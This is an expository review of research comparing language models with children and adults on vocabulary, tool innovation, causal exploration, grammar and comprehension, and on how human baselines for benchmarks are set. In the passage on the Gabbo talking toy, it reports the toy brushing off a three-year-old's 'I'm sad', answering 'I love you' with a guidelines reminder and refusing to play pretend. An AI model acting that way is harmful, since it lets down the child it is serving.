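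The model knew the same words each time. A small model often ran out of space for its answer while it was still reasoning, so the drop to 48.2% is weak evidence about its vocabulary. The highest score is probably closest to what it knew, since guessing would score only 25%. But choosing the best of many instructions after seeing the results tends to overstate a model's ability slightly.

No single set of instructions worked best for every model and task. Reasoning step by step raised the same small model's mathematics score from 29.6% to 57.0%. On matrix reasoning, telling an 8-billion-parameter model that it was an expert raised its score by 12.7 percentage points, but doing the same with a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family lowered its score by 20.3 points. The main study used short, plain instructions that worked tolerably for all the models. This makes comparisons between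 models fair, but some models could have scored higher with instructions that suited them.

### From single words to sentences

*DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison by several of the same researchers, concentrated on language. It used seven tests of words, sentences and meaning, with results from infants, older children and adults. It, too, scored models on how closely their choices resembled people's.

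In the easiest test, toddlers hear "Look at the dog!" while researchers measure how long they look at each of two pictures. The best models resembled the toddlers about as closely as one half of the toddlers resembled the other. The models did much worse with sentences such as "The brown horse chases the white dog", where one of the wrong pictures shows a brown dog chasing a white horse. The best model differed from the 11- and 12-year-olds who took this test by 0.58, compared with 0.03 between two halves of the children and 0.91 for an untrained model. This failure was largely one of language, because even a test-taker who recognises the animals and colours needs the word order to choose correctly.

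By 2026, sentence understanding was one of the models' stronger tasks in LEVANTE-bench. DevBench (2024) and LEVANTE-bench used different questions, scoring and kinds of model, so they do not show how large the improvement was. Most models in DevBench could only rate how well a picture matched a caption, while those in LEVANTE-bench write answers. DevBench is still useful for testing smaller experimental systems, including the models trained on first-person video in *EgoBabyVLM* (2026).

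### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Some psychologists have argued that children are better than models at using what they know to solve a new problem. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), three psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley tested this with everyday objects. In one problem, the participant has to hold a hot cup of coffee without the usual cardboard sleeve, and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent plant. The lid goes with the sleeve but doesn't help, while the pot would protect the hand. In another problem, described in Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task*, the participant has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The teapot works because its round base can be traced.

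The researchers tested 42 children aged 3 to 7 and 30 adults. The children chose the useful object 85.2% of the time, the adults 95.7%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%. When asked instead which object goes best with the usual tool, GPT-4 did about as well as the people. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough to find new uses for things. The headline's "trounce" describes the older models better than GPT-4, which scored only nine points below the children.

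Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, disputed the conclusion. They pointed out that the children were further behind the adults than GPT-4 was behind the children, yet nobody had concluded that children struggle to innovate. They wrote 20 new problems, which could not have been in any model's training data, and made them harder by adding a second object that goes with the usual tool. In their second experiment, GPT-4o scored 86.0% when told to consider each object before choosing. British adults scored 88.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. No children took this version, but adults did better than children on the original problems, so GPT-4o would probably have done at least as well as children aged 3 to 7 on the new ones.

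One problem was to carry water without a glass, and the answer was a swimming cap. In its explanations, GPT-3.5 sometimes rejected the cap because its purpose is to keep water out, and missed that an upside-down cap would hold water. GPT-4o recognized this. GPT-3.5 could write good sentences about swimming caps, so its failure was one of functional competence rather than grammar. It could not apply what it had written about the cap to a new purpose.

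Some weaknesses remained in 2025. Both GPT models did very badly when they had to choose a tool for cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. About 80% of people chose a ruler, but the models mostly chose a vegetable peeler, on the grounds that a ruler isn't sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to learn how easily a thin, hard edge goes through a cucumber without ever handling one. With nine objects to choose from, people scored 79.1% and GPT-4o 71.0%. When the researchers showed the four original objects as pictures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 75.3% to 47.3%. The problems were the same, so its extra mistakes were visual. GPT-4o did about as well with pictures as with words.

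Models seem at first to do much worse on a more recent test. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models about 14,000 problems that require choosing an object and the part of it to use, such as the tip of a key for opening a sealed box. GPT-5.2 chose the intended object 52% of the time, but chose both the intended object and the intended part only 18% of the time.

Qian and colleagues compare the models with an answer key, not with people, so their results don't show how a model compares with a child. GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, wrote the key. It first described thousands of objects, part by part, with possible uses for each, and then invented problems that those uses would solve. When it later tried to solve the problems, it usually missed the intended answer. Perhaps finding an unusual use is harder than inventing a problem for one. But many of the problems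 may have several sensible solutions, although the researchers had a model check for better alternatives. The low score is good evidence that models often miss the intended solution, but weaker evidence that they cannot find a workable one.

### Gopnik's argument about exploration

Alison Gopnik, the senior psychologist of the Berkeley group, still argues that models lack something young children have. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) tells three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. She used the first two to explain what models are at a talk that the John Templeton Foundation supported and later described. Gopnik thinks AI is like stone soup, which travellers claim to make from stones while the villagers supply all the food. Developers supply the method, and millions of people supply the text and pictures that make the result worth having. People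 tend to imagine AI instead as a golem, the clay creature of legend that comes to life and escapes its maker's control.

In this view, a language model is a cultural technology, like writing, printing or a library, that gives people access to what others have already found out. Gopnik developed the idea with three other researchers in a 2025 article in *Science*. Children also learn from what other people tell them, but they can try something themselves, see what happens and change their minds. Gopnik said at the talk that four-year-olds are "incredibly good" at thinking of something new, adults are "not so good" and large models are "terrible".

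Her best evidence comes from experiments with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called "blickets", are on it. Because both the machine and the word are invented, nobody can already know the answer from reading. Yiu and colleagues report that four-year-olds who played freely with an on-screen version worked out which objects were blickets. When the researchers gave several language models a written account of what the children had done and seen, the models had trouble drawing the right conclusions.

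Those models could not choose their own experiments. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik also co-wrote, both models and adults could. Each was given a machine and four objects, two of which, called "nexioms", made it work. Sometimes either nexiom was enough, and sometimes the machine needed both. Participants could test any combination of objects as often as they liked before naming the nexioms and the rule.

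A player starts with 32 possible explanations, because there are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules for each set. If one nexiom is enough to turn on the machine, any object that turns it on alone must be a nexiom. If the machine needs both nexioms, neither works alone. Even after finding a pair that works, the player still has to rule out other explanations, so this version takes more tests.

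| Player | Solved, either object enough | Solved, both objects needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both versions. On the harder one, its successful attempts averaged about ten tests, against about eleven for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models remained below the best people, but they defined the best people as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. The other models' results give more support to Gopnik's view, since most did much worse when the machine needed both objects.

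Yiu and colleagues had proposed that if a model can reproduce an ability, people may be able to learn it by imitation, and if it can't, the ability may require contact with the world. They placed finding new uses for objects and discovering causes in the second group, but later models did well on tests of both. By the same reasoning, much of what these tests measure can be learned from what other people have written.

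Gopnik could fairly reply that GPT-5 played a small text game in which researchers supplied the question and a list of permitted actions, whereas a child in a kitchen decides for herself what to investigate. The 2026 experiment also included no children. In earlier studies, preschoolers were better than adults at recognising from the same evidence that a machine needs two objects together, so beating the adults does not show that GPT-5 would beat four-year-olds. At the talk, Gopnik said that she would think differently about a system that could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result. GPT-5 changed its conclusions in response to its own experiments, but only within the game. "Terrible" no longer fairly describes the best models' ability to learn from experiments, but they have not yet shown a young child's habit of starting them.

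### Can a model talk like a child?

Children practise conversation more than any other use of language. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (Liu and Fourtassi, 2024) compared replies from GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3 with 40 real conversations between children aged 2 to 5 and their caregivers, mostly about 300 turns long. In some trials, a model replied to one remark from a real child or caregiver. In others, two copies of a model talked to each other, one playing the child and the other the caregiver.

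When replying to single remarks, the models imitated children fairly well. Their sentences grew longer and more complicated with the age of the child they were playing, as real children's do. GPT-4o was generally closer to the children than Llama 3. But when two copies talked to each other, the one playing the child began to use sentences that were too long, even after the researchers had set a maximum length.

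The clearest difference appeared when the models played the parent. In every version of the experiment, they stayed too close to what the child had just said and introduced too little that was new. Real parents follow a child's lead but also change the subject, notice things in the room and remember what happened yesterday. This failure has more to do with social judgement than with words or grammar, which the models matched much better. It is also partly a result of the test, because a model working only from a transcript cannot see the room or remember the previous day.

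Models also have difficulty imitating older children's writing. Woloszyn and Gagl (2025), in *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?*, took 1,922 descriptions of picture stories by 251 German schoolchildren, whose average age was 9.6. They had GPT-4V, and later GPT-4o, write the same number in the role of a child that age. The children used 6,364 different words, GPT-4V used 3,855, and GPT-4o, which was shown two examples of children's work each time, used 2,354. Nouns made up 30% of the children's words and 24% of GPT-4o's. One of GPT-4o's most common long words was the German for "picture description", which came from its instructions rather than the stories.

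The 251 children each had their own favourite words, while the researchers gave one model nearly the same instructions almost two thousand times. The small vocabulary therefore does not mean that GPT-4o knows fewer German words than a 9-year-old. A fairer test of variety would have the model play a different character each time. A model that sounds unlike a child may still understand children well, just as many adults can talk easily with a 9-year-old but cannot write convincingly as one.

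### Talking toys

Young children talk to language models through soft toys with a voice chatbot inside. University of Cambridge researchers published a study of one such toy, Gabbo, on 13 March 2026, according to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026). Gabbo's chatbot came from OpenAI, as Sim reports in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child 'Psychological Safety' Concerns*. The researchers filmed 14 children playing with the toy at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent. The children were aged 3 to 5, and the researchers had found only seven relevant earlier studies worldwide, according to The Doctor Will See You Now.

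The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes several conversations that went wrong. In one, a three-year-old told the toy, "I'm sad." It misheard, told the child not to worry because it was "a happy little bot", and suggested carrying on with the fun. The toy also sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, which Dezeen (2026) lists among the reasons it was poor at playing with more than one person. Both failures began with hearing, since the toy has to work out what was said and who said it before it can reply appropriately.

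A 3-year-old's family know how she pronounces words and what she is likely to be talking about. A toy lacks this information, and other people may be speaking in the same room. If the toy also fails to respond when she interrupts, as Gabbo sometimes did, she can't correct it. Several of the children who used Gabbo became visibly frustrated.

Other failures had nothing to do with hearing. When a five-year-old said "I love you", the toy replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". The reply was grammatical and apparently a response to the child's affection, but absurd as an answer to a five-year-old. It showed poor social judgement, though not necessarily by the language model, because the wording suggests a safety rule that someone had added to the product. When a three-year-old offered the toy an imaginary present, it answered, "I can't open the present",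 and changed the subject. The toy processed the words well enough to refer to the present, but it did not join in the game by pretending to unwrap it, as most three-year-olds would have.

The study covered only 14 children and one product so that the researchers could watch each child closely. It therefore cannot show how often such problems happen, or whether a newer model in the same toy would do better. A tester could type the children's exact words into the same chatbot to find out how many of the problems come from speech recognition errors. If it responded kindly to a typed "I'm sad", better speech recognition would solve much of the problem. Its developers would have to train it to play pretend if it still refused the imaginary present.

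## Do models judge grammar and meaning as people do?

The talking toy's sentences were grammatical even when they were bad replies to a child. Language models seldom make grammatical mistakes in English, and some researchers take this as evidence that the models have learned the rules. Others think a model can produce correct sentences without knowing what makes them correct. The two sides have tested models on the same sentences and reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they measured the models' knowledge in different ways.

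### Asking for a verdict

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They reasoned that anyone who has learned a rule should notice every time a sentence breaks it. For example, an adult who says "I ate an apple" will reliably reject "I eated an apple".

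The researchers used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, to test eight points of grammar, including adjective order, subject-verb agreement and nested clauses. An example of nesting is "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", which means that the clinic hired the nurse, who admitted the patient, who met Jack. They gave each sentence to each model ten times, which produced 2,400 answers.

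| Model | Answers that were "yes" | Correct answers | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 51% |
| davinci-003 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57.0% | 82% | 68% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two because exactly half the sentences were grammatical. A program that always answered "yes" would get 50% right, and none of the models did much better. Davinci-003 accepted nearly every grammatical sentence, but it also accepted about five in six of the ungrammatical ones. The models' answers were also inconsistent. When a model judged the same sentence ten times, an average of 1.84 answers differed from its more frequent one.

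Eighty native speakers each judged ten of the same sentences, with ten repetitions. They did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones. Their answers became steadier with repetition, but the models' answers did not. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell possible from impossible English as people do, and so were poor theories of human language.

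### Comparing probabilities instead

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that the question tests both a model's grammar and its ability to report on that grammar. To measure the grammar alone, they paired each sentence with one that differed only in the feature at issue, forming a minimal pair. They then checked which sentence in each pair was more probable according to davinci-002 and davinci-003. The models got all or nearly all the pairs right on seven of the eight points of grammar. The exception was nested clauses, where people had scored only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

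People had also accepted a sentence more often when the models gave it a higher probability relative to its partner, with a correlation of 0.74 for davinci-002 and 0.67 for davinci-003. Some of people's supposed errors were probably differences of opinion. The original study counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of that kind.

People had also answered by pressing one of two keys, while the models could write anything. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the version given to people, only davinci-002 still leaned towards "yes". Both davinci models stayed close to 50%, so the wording was not their main problem. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people, even by the original answer key. Some of the sentences may have been in these newer models' training data, although that would not explain why the older models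 did so well when tested on probabilities.

### One pair of sentences, two methods

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared prompting a model with measuring the probabilities it assigns, using pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". To take invented numbers, suppose that after "Every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 0.03 and "have" 0.001, and that it gives "studied" the same probability after either. The correct sentence is then 30 times as probable as the other, so the model gets the pair right by the probability measure.

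Now suppose a researcher asks the same model to answer yes or no to whether "Every child have studied" is a good English sentence. The model still predicts the next word, but that word is now the answer. The low probability of "have" can affect the answer only if the model treats the sentence as something to judge, interprets "good sentence" correctly, and makes "no" more probable because "have" was improbable.

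Suppose the model does this only in part, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 for the correct sentence and 0.60 for the wrong one. The lower probability for the wrong sentence shows that the grammatical mistake affected the model's output. But "yes" is still the more likely answer for both sentences, so the model gets one out of two right, the same score as a program that always answers "yes" regardless of the grammar.

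These numbers would also produce unstable answers. Chatbots usually pick each word at random, weighted by its probability, so if the researcher asked about the wrong sentence ten times, this model would say "yes" about six times and "no" about four. Dentella and colleagues used the models' default settings, which could explain much of the inconsistency they recorded. That inconsistency would still matter to someone using the model to check an essay.

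Hu and Levy tested six models on 735 pairs of sentences, and comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Asking a model to choose between the two sentences worked better than asking about one at a time, at least for models that did better than guessing. In the example above, a model asked to choose could get credit for noticing the mistake without pushing "yes" below 50%. Hu and Levy conclude that a poor score on direct questions cannot show that a model lacks a piece of grammar. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, most studies of models' behaviour avoid asking for grammatical judgments because the method is unreliable.

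However, outside researchers often can't look up a model's word probabilities, and asking the model may then be the only test available to them. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any word they chose in one of its GPT-3.5 models.

### Rare words and long sentences

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued in *Reply to Hu et al* that their critics had held models to an easier standard than people. A person can reject "Every child have studied" without seeing the correct version, while the probability method always supplies it for comparison. So they looked for a cut-off that would separate good sentences from bad ones by probability alone. Even the best cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, about the same as when the models answered questions.

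This result is strong evidence that a sentence's probability is a poor measure of its grammaticality, because probability also reflects meaning, word frequency and sentence length. Each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a long grammatical sentence will usually be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. But a program with perfect grammar would fail the cut-off test for the same reasons, so the result doesn't show that the models lack grammar.

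The objection limits what minimal pairs can prove. A model that prefers "has" to "have" after "Every child" is sensitive to the rule, but it may not have anything like the idea of a mistake, which people can apply to a sentence on its own. The davinci models passed the minimal-pair test but failed when judging single sentences. GPT-4 did well when asked directly, so its abilities went beyond a preference within pairs.

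### The allowance psychologists make for children

A 3-year-old who says "two shoes" may be unable to say what is wrong with "two shoe". Young children are much better at speaking than at judging sentences, so psychologists don't conclude from this that she hasn't learned the plural. They use the term "task demands" for the extra things a test requires, such as understanding the question or remembering the instructions.

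Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they hurt younger children more than older ones. They used 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the two sentences in each pair, and also asked the model which sentence was more correct. Comparing probabilities generally gave higher scores than asking, but the advantage was smaller for larger models. When asked, two families of models scored no better than guessing, whatever their size. The overall link between model size and this advantage was only just statistically significant for grammar, but a similar trend for predicting the last word of a passage was much clearer.

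Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training, using ten saved copies. Its probabilities for the next word were good early on, but its answers to questions about the next word took longer to improve, so a tester who only asked questions would have dated the ability too late. They argue that a weaker system, whether a model or a child, has less capacity to spare for the demands of the test itself. They do not claim that a small model resembles a young child.

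An allowance like this could excuse any failure, unless researchers can test whether the ability is really missing. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) describes how psychologists have done this with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall and just have poor control of their hands. A chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky could not have pronounced English words, so researchers raised him with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

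For comparisons between people and machines, Firestone proposes three ways to make the test fair:

- Give the machine human limits. A program that recognises pictures could receive images blurred at the edges, as they are in human vision.
- Give people the machine's limits. If the program must choose from a fixed list of labels, people should too.
- Give each a task that suits it, even if the tasks differ, so that both have a chance to show the same knowledge.

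Hu and colleagues compared models' probabilities with people's key presses, which gave each side a task that suited it. Leivada and colleagues in effect wanted the models to work under human conditions, judging one sentence at a time without seeing the other sentence in the pair. The preparation before a test also has to be comparable. Andrew Lampinen examined comparisons of people and models on nested sentences. The people had received instructions and practice and the models had not, so the comparisons partly measured the effect of practice.

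The models' failure on the 80 sentences seems to reflect how they were tested more than a lack of grammatical knowledge. It largely disappeared when researchers measured the probabilities the models assigned to sentences instead of asking for judgments, and stronger models no longer failed even when asked. In *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), a follow-up to the first study, GPT-4 also changed its verdicts less often than GPT-3.5 or Google's Bard, though all three were less consistent on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones.

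### Who deceived whom?

Dentella, Günther and colleagues avoided questions about grammar in their next study, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023; final version 2024). They asked seven models 40 questions about very short texts. One text was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. Chatbots are built to answer people's questions, so the test did not demand an unusual skill.

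Each model answered each question three times at any length and three times in one word, giving 1,680 answers in total. GPT-4 got 83% right, and Llama 2 and Falcon got 66% each. The other four, including Google's Bard and Gemini, did no better than guessing. The 400 people tested gave 24,000 answers and got about 90% right, and 51 of them made no mistakes. Some of the models' errors were very unlike a person's. Gemini was told that John "read to himself, Anthony and Franck" and was asked whether anyone had read to Franck. It answered that it needed more information, such as what John was reading.

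Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*. Two of them, Hu and Mahowald, had also written the earlier reply about grammar. The team argues that the questions are harder than they look because they contain many names and irrelevant facts. Sixty new participants who could see the text and the question together scored 85%. Another 60, who could not look back at the text once they saw the question, scored 73%. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5, did better than both groups.

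A model can use the whole text when it answers, so it is fairer to compare it with the people who could look back at the text. The reasoning models beat those people too, so the result does not depend on making the test harder for people. However, the questions had been public for some time and could have been in GPT-5's training data.

Part of the original gap came from the way the answers were collected and marked. Llama 2 had scored 66% when it wrote out its answers, but when Rakshit and colleagues compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no", the correct word was more probable on every question. They also had 350 people re-mark the models' 840 longer answers. The new markers clearly disagreed with 245 of the original marks, and in 191 of these cases they accepted an answer that the first study had marked wrong. Falcon, for instance, had received no credit for correctly saying that Molly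 laughed at Andrew.

Other mistakes came from reading too much into the text. Four in ten questions were about actions people often return, such as kissing or hugging. The answer key allows only what the text states, but if Molly kissed Donna, readers may naturally assume that Donna kissed her back. People, Bard and Gemini all made more mistakes on these questions. This makes some of the models' errors look more human, but it doesn't explain Gemini's trouble with Franck.

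### The same questions in Japanese

Some models still fail badly outside English. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) adapted the comprehension test to 11 more languages and compared three models with 40 native speakers of each language. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers in five of the 12 languages.

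| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

In Spanish, GPT-4o performed statistically as well as people, but in Japanese all three models were close to guessing. Native speakers answered nearly all the Japanese questions correctly, so the questions themselves can't have been confusing. None of the models did best in English, although people usually assume it is their best language. The models tended to do better in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish, and having many speakers helped most in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

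A model that can work out who deceived whom in Spanish evidently can't always do the same in Japanese. An adult native speaker of both languages would be very unlikely to fall from 94% to 59% on sentences this simple, though a bilingual child may also be better in one language than the other. Moskvina and colleagues did not test o1-mini or GPT-5, so it is unclear how far step-by-step reasoning would close the gap. Their results do show that success on the English questions is poor evidence of a model's general comprehension.

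### Models as linguists

Linguists judge whether a sentence is acceptable and also explain how it is put together. People acquire this skill of explaining later than speech, and most adults never learn it formally. In the 2025 version of *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) tested it in the models GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1, which reasons step by step before answering.

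One test sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out". It can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted another woman expelled. The models had to label the sentence as ambiguous or unambiguous, then draw a tree diagram for each reading to show which words belong together. "Her cast" forms a unit in the first reading, and "cast out" does in the second.

All four models said that the sentence was ambiguous. This shows very little, because every sentence in that part of the test was ambiguous, so a model biased towards "yes" would have got full marks. The diagrams were more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled "her cast" as a noun phrase in both diagrams, and GPT-4's diagrams were too confused to interpret. Only o1 separated the two readings correctly, although it made some unusual choices, such as calling "out" an adjective.

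The test had 120 problems, all newly written so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In 30 of them, the model had to discover a rule of pronunciation from 40 invented words, much as the children in Berko's study had to extend the plural to "wug". Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers. o1 did far better than the other models at drawing trees and at finding the rules of pronunciation. Beguš and colleagues suggest that it did better because it reasons step by step, since human linguists also solve such problems in stages. But o1 differed from the other models in other ways too, so the experiment can't confirm this.

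Even good analysts disagree about what counts as grammatical. Rakshit and colleagues asked 120 people to rate, from 1 to 7, seven difficult sentences that the comprehension study had used as examples of models' mistakes. People's average rating conflicted with the linguists' official verdict on six of the seven. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 with a neutral instruction, and at 0.89 when it was told to answer as a linguist who studies how people actually use language. When told to answer as an expert in formal syntax, it agreed with the official verdict on five of the seven sentences. GPT-5.1, a newer reasoning model, also matched five with that instruction.

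## What does it mean when a model reaches human level on a language benchmark?

A model is usually said to have reached human level on a language benchmark when its score passes the human baseline, which is the score of a particular group of people on all or part of the same benchmark. Norms for children's tests come from large samples, but a human baseline often comes from a handful of crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. Other people, or the same people with more practice, would have scored differently.

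### How researchers make a baseline

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), one of the best-known language benchmarks, has nine English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable or whether two questions mean the same thing. To measure how well people do on it, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and turned away anyone who got fewer than 65% of the examples right. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and the majority's answer counted as the human answer. The average human score over the nine tasks was 87.1 out of 100.

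Pooling the workers' answers probably raised this number considerably. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five will be right 94% of the time. Most individuals would therefore score lower than a baseline set by majority vote.

Voting among workers doesn't correct their errors when the instructions mislead them all in the same way. On the items where all five workers agreed, the human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while the score of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, rose only from 80.5 to 83.5. Nangia and Bowman think that unclear instructions had lowered the human score, while BERT had learned from thousands of examples which answers would be marked correct.

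The comparison also depends on expertise and practice. On the grammar task, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, but linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. On the question-matching task, BERT was right 89.3% of the time and the crowdworkers 80.4%, but BERT had trained on 364,000 examples and the crowdworkers had seen 20. When the researchers limited BERT to 1,000 examples, it scored 77.8%, below the crowdworkers.

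### How models passed GLUE and SuperGLUE

The best GLUE score was 70.0 when the benchmark appeared in 2018. It reached 83.9 in May 2019 and 88.4 by early July, above the human baseline. In response, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced *SuperGLUE*, a harder set of eight tasks. They wanted tasks beyond the systems of the time but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. From about 30 proposals, they dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. The gap between people and machines therefore came partly from this selection, and it closed quickly. By 2023, people ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's public leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's.

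Both benchmarks are described as testing "general language understanding" or something similar. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) objects that this presents success on a few tasks as progress towards understanding language in general. For practical reasons, SuperGLUE was also limited to tasks that a computer could mark and that already had public training data, which ruled out most of what people do in conversation.

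### The trophy and the suitcase

One SuperGLUE task uses Winograd schemas, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as a better test of machine understanding than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history. Davis wrote most of the published schemas, at a rate of about three an hour. The most famous is Levesque's own:

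- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. A program that always picks the nearest noun, or always picks the subject, will give the same answer both times and be right once. Any rule that ignores the last word gets 50%. A person gets both right by knowing that an object has to be smaller than its container, so "too large" can explain the problem only if it describes the trophy, and "too small" only if it describes the suitcase.

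Levesque's rules excluded sentences with easier clues. They ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant. They also ruled out "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. In May 2019, a language model with extra training on such problems reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November another had reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

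Passing the test did not convince its creators that the machines had common sense. They had wanted a challenge that was (a) easy for people, (b) easy to mark and (c) an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that it "succeeded at (a) and (b), but not at (c)". The creators had assumed that machines would need common sense to interpret these sentences because people use it, but a model trained on enormous amounts of text could apparently interpret them another way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would solve this narrow problem without making progress on the larger one.

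Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that many small questions of a single kind can ever test common sense. They suggest longer tasks with open-ended answers, which are much harder to mark. Their criticism of the test implies that the 2019 models' high scores did not establish whether the models had common sense.

### Were the scores superhuman?

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores used to support claims that machines understood language better than people. The best systems had beaten people on six of SuperGLUE's ten sets of questions (including two diagnostic sets) and on SQuAD, which tests finding answers to questions in Wikipedia passages.

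On most SuperGLUE tasks, the people who set the human baseline answered only a sample of the questions. For BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions typed into Google, they answered 100 of 3,245 and got 89%, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The best model scored 92.4%, but its lead might be due only to which questions the people happened to get.

Reported pay for the human baselines ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on the tasks for which SuperGLUE collected its own baselines. Relative to people, the models did best on two reading tasks, the one that paid $3.60 and another with no reported pay. Low pay may have made people careless, but this comparison can't prove it because the tasks differed in other ways. The scoring also varied. Most baselines used a majority vote, but one averaged individual scores. The first version of SQuAD marked one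 worker's answer against those of the others, so a reasonable difference of opinion counted as a mistake.

Some of the answer keys were wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the keyed answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. In a question about what affects an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong. A careful reader loses marks on such items, but a model may give the keyed answer by chance or because it has learned the habits of the people who made the key.

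Other items have no clear answer. At a language technology conference in Copenhagen, 25 people looked at six pairs of contexts from SuperGLUE and judged whether a word had the same meaning in both. The majority disagreed with the answer key on three of the six. For example, "fall" has the same meaning in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces" according to the key, but 17 of the 24 people who answered thought the meanings were different. Six items are too few to estimate how often the key is wrong.

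Declerck and colleagues looked for errors mainly in tasks where people had scored suspiciously low, so their examples don't show how common errors are overall. They concluded that nobody had good evidence of superhuman language understanding, but acknowledged that they couldn't show people were still better than the models.

### Contamination, shortcuts and saturation

Even when the baseline is sound, a high score can mislead if the test is contaminated, meaning that test items or close copies of them were in the model's training data. Declerck and colleagues cite a case in which BART, an early language model, answered factual questions from memory. It answered 76% correctly when the question had appeared in its training data, and less than 2% when neither the question nor its answer had. People can't recall facts they have never encountered either, so the drop is weak evidence about BART's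 grasp of English. But it does mean that the overall score depended heavily on how much of the test BART had already seen.

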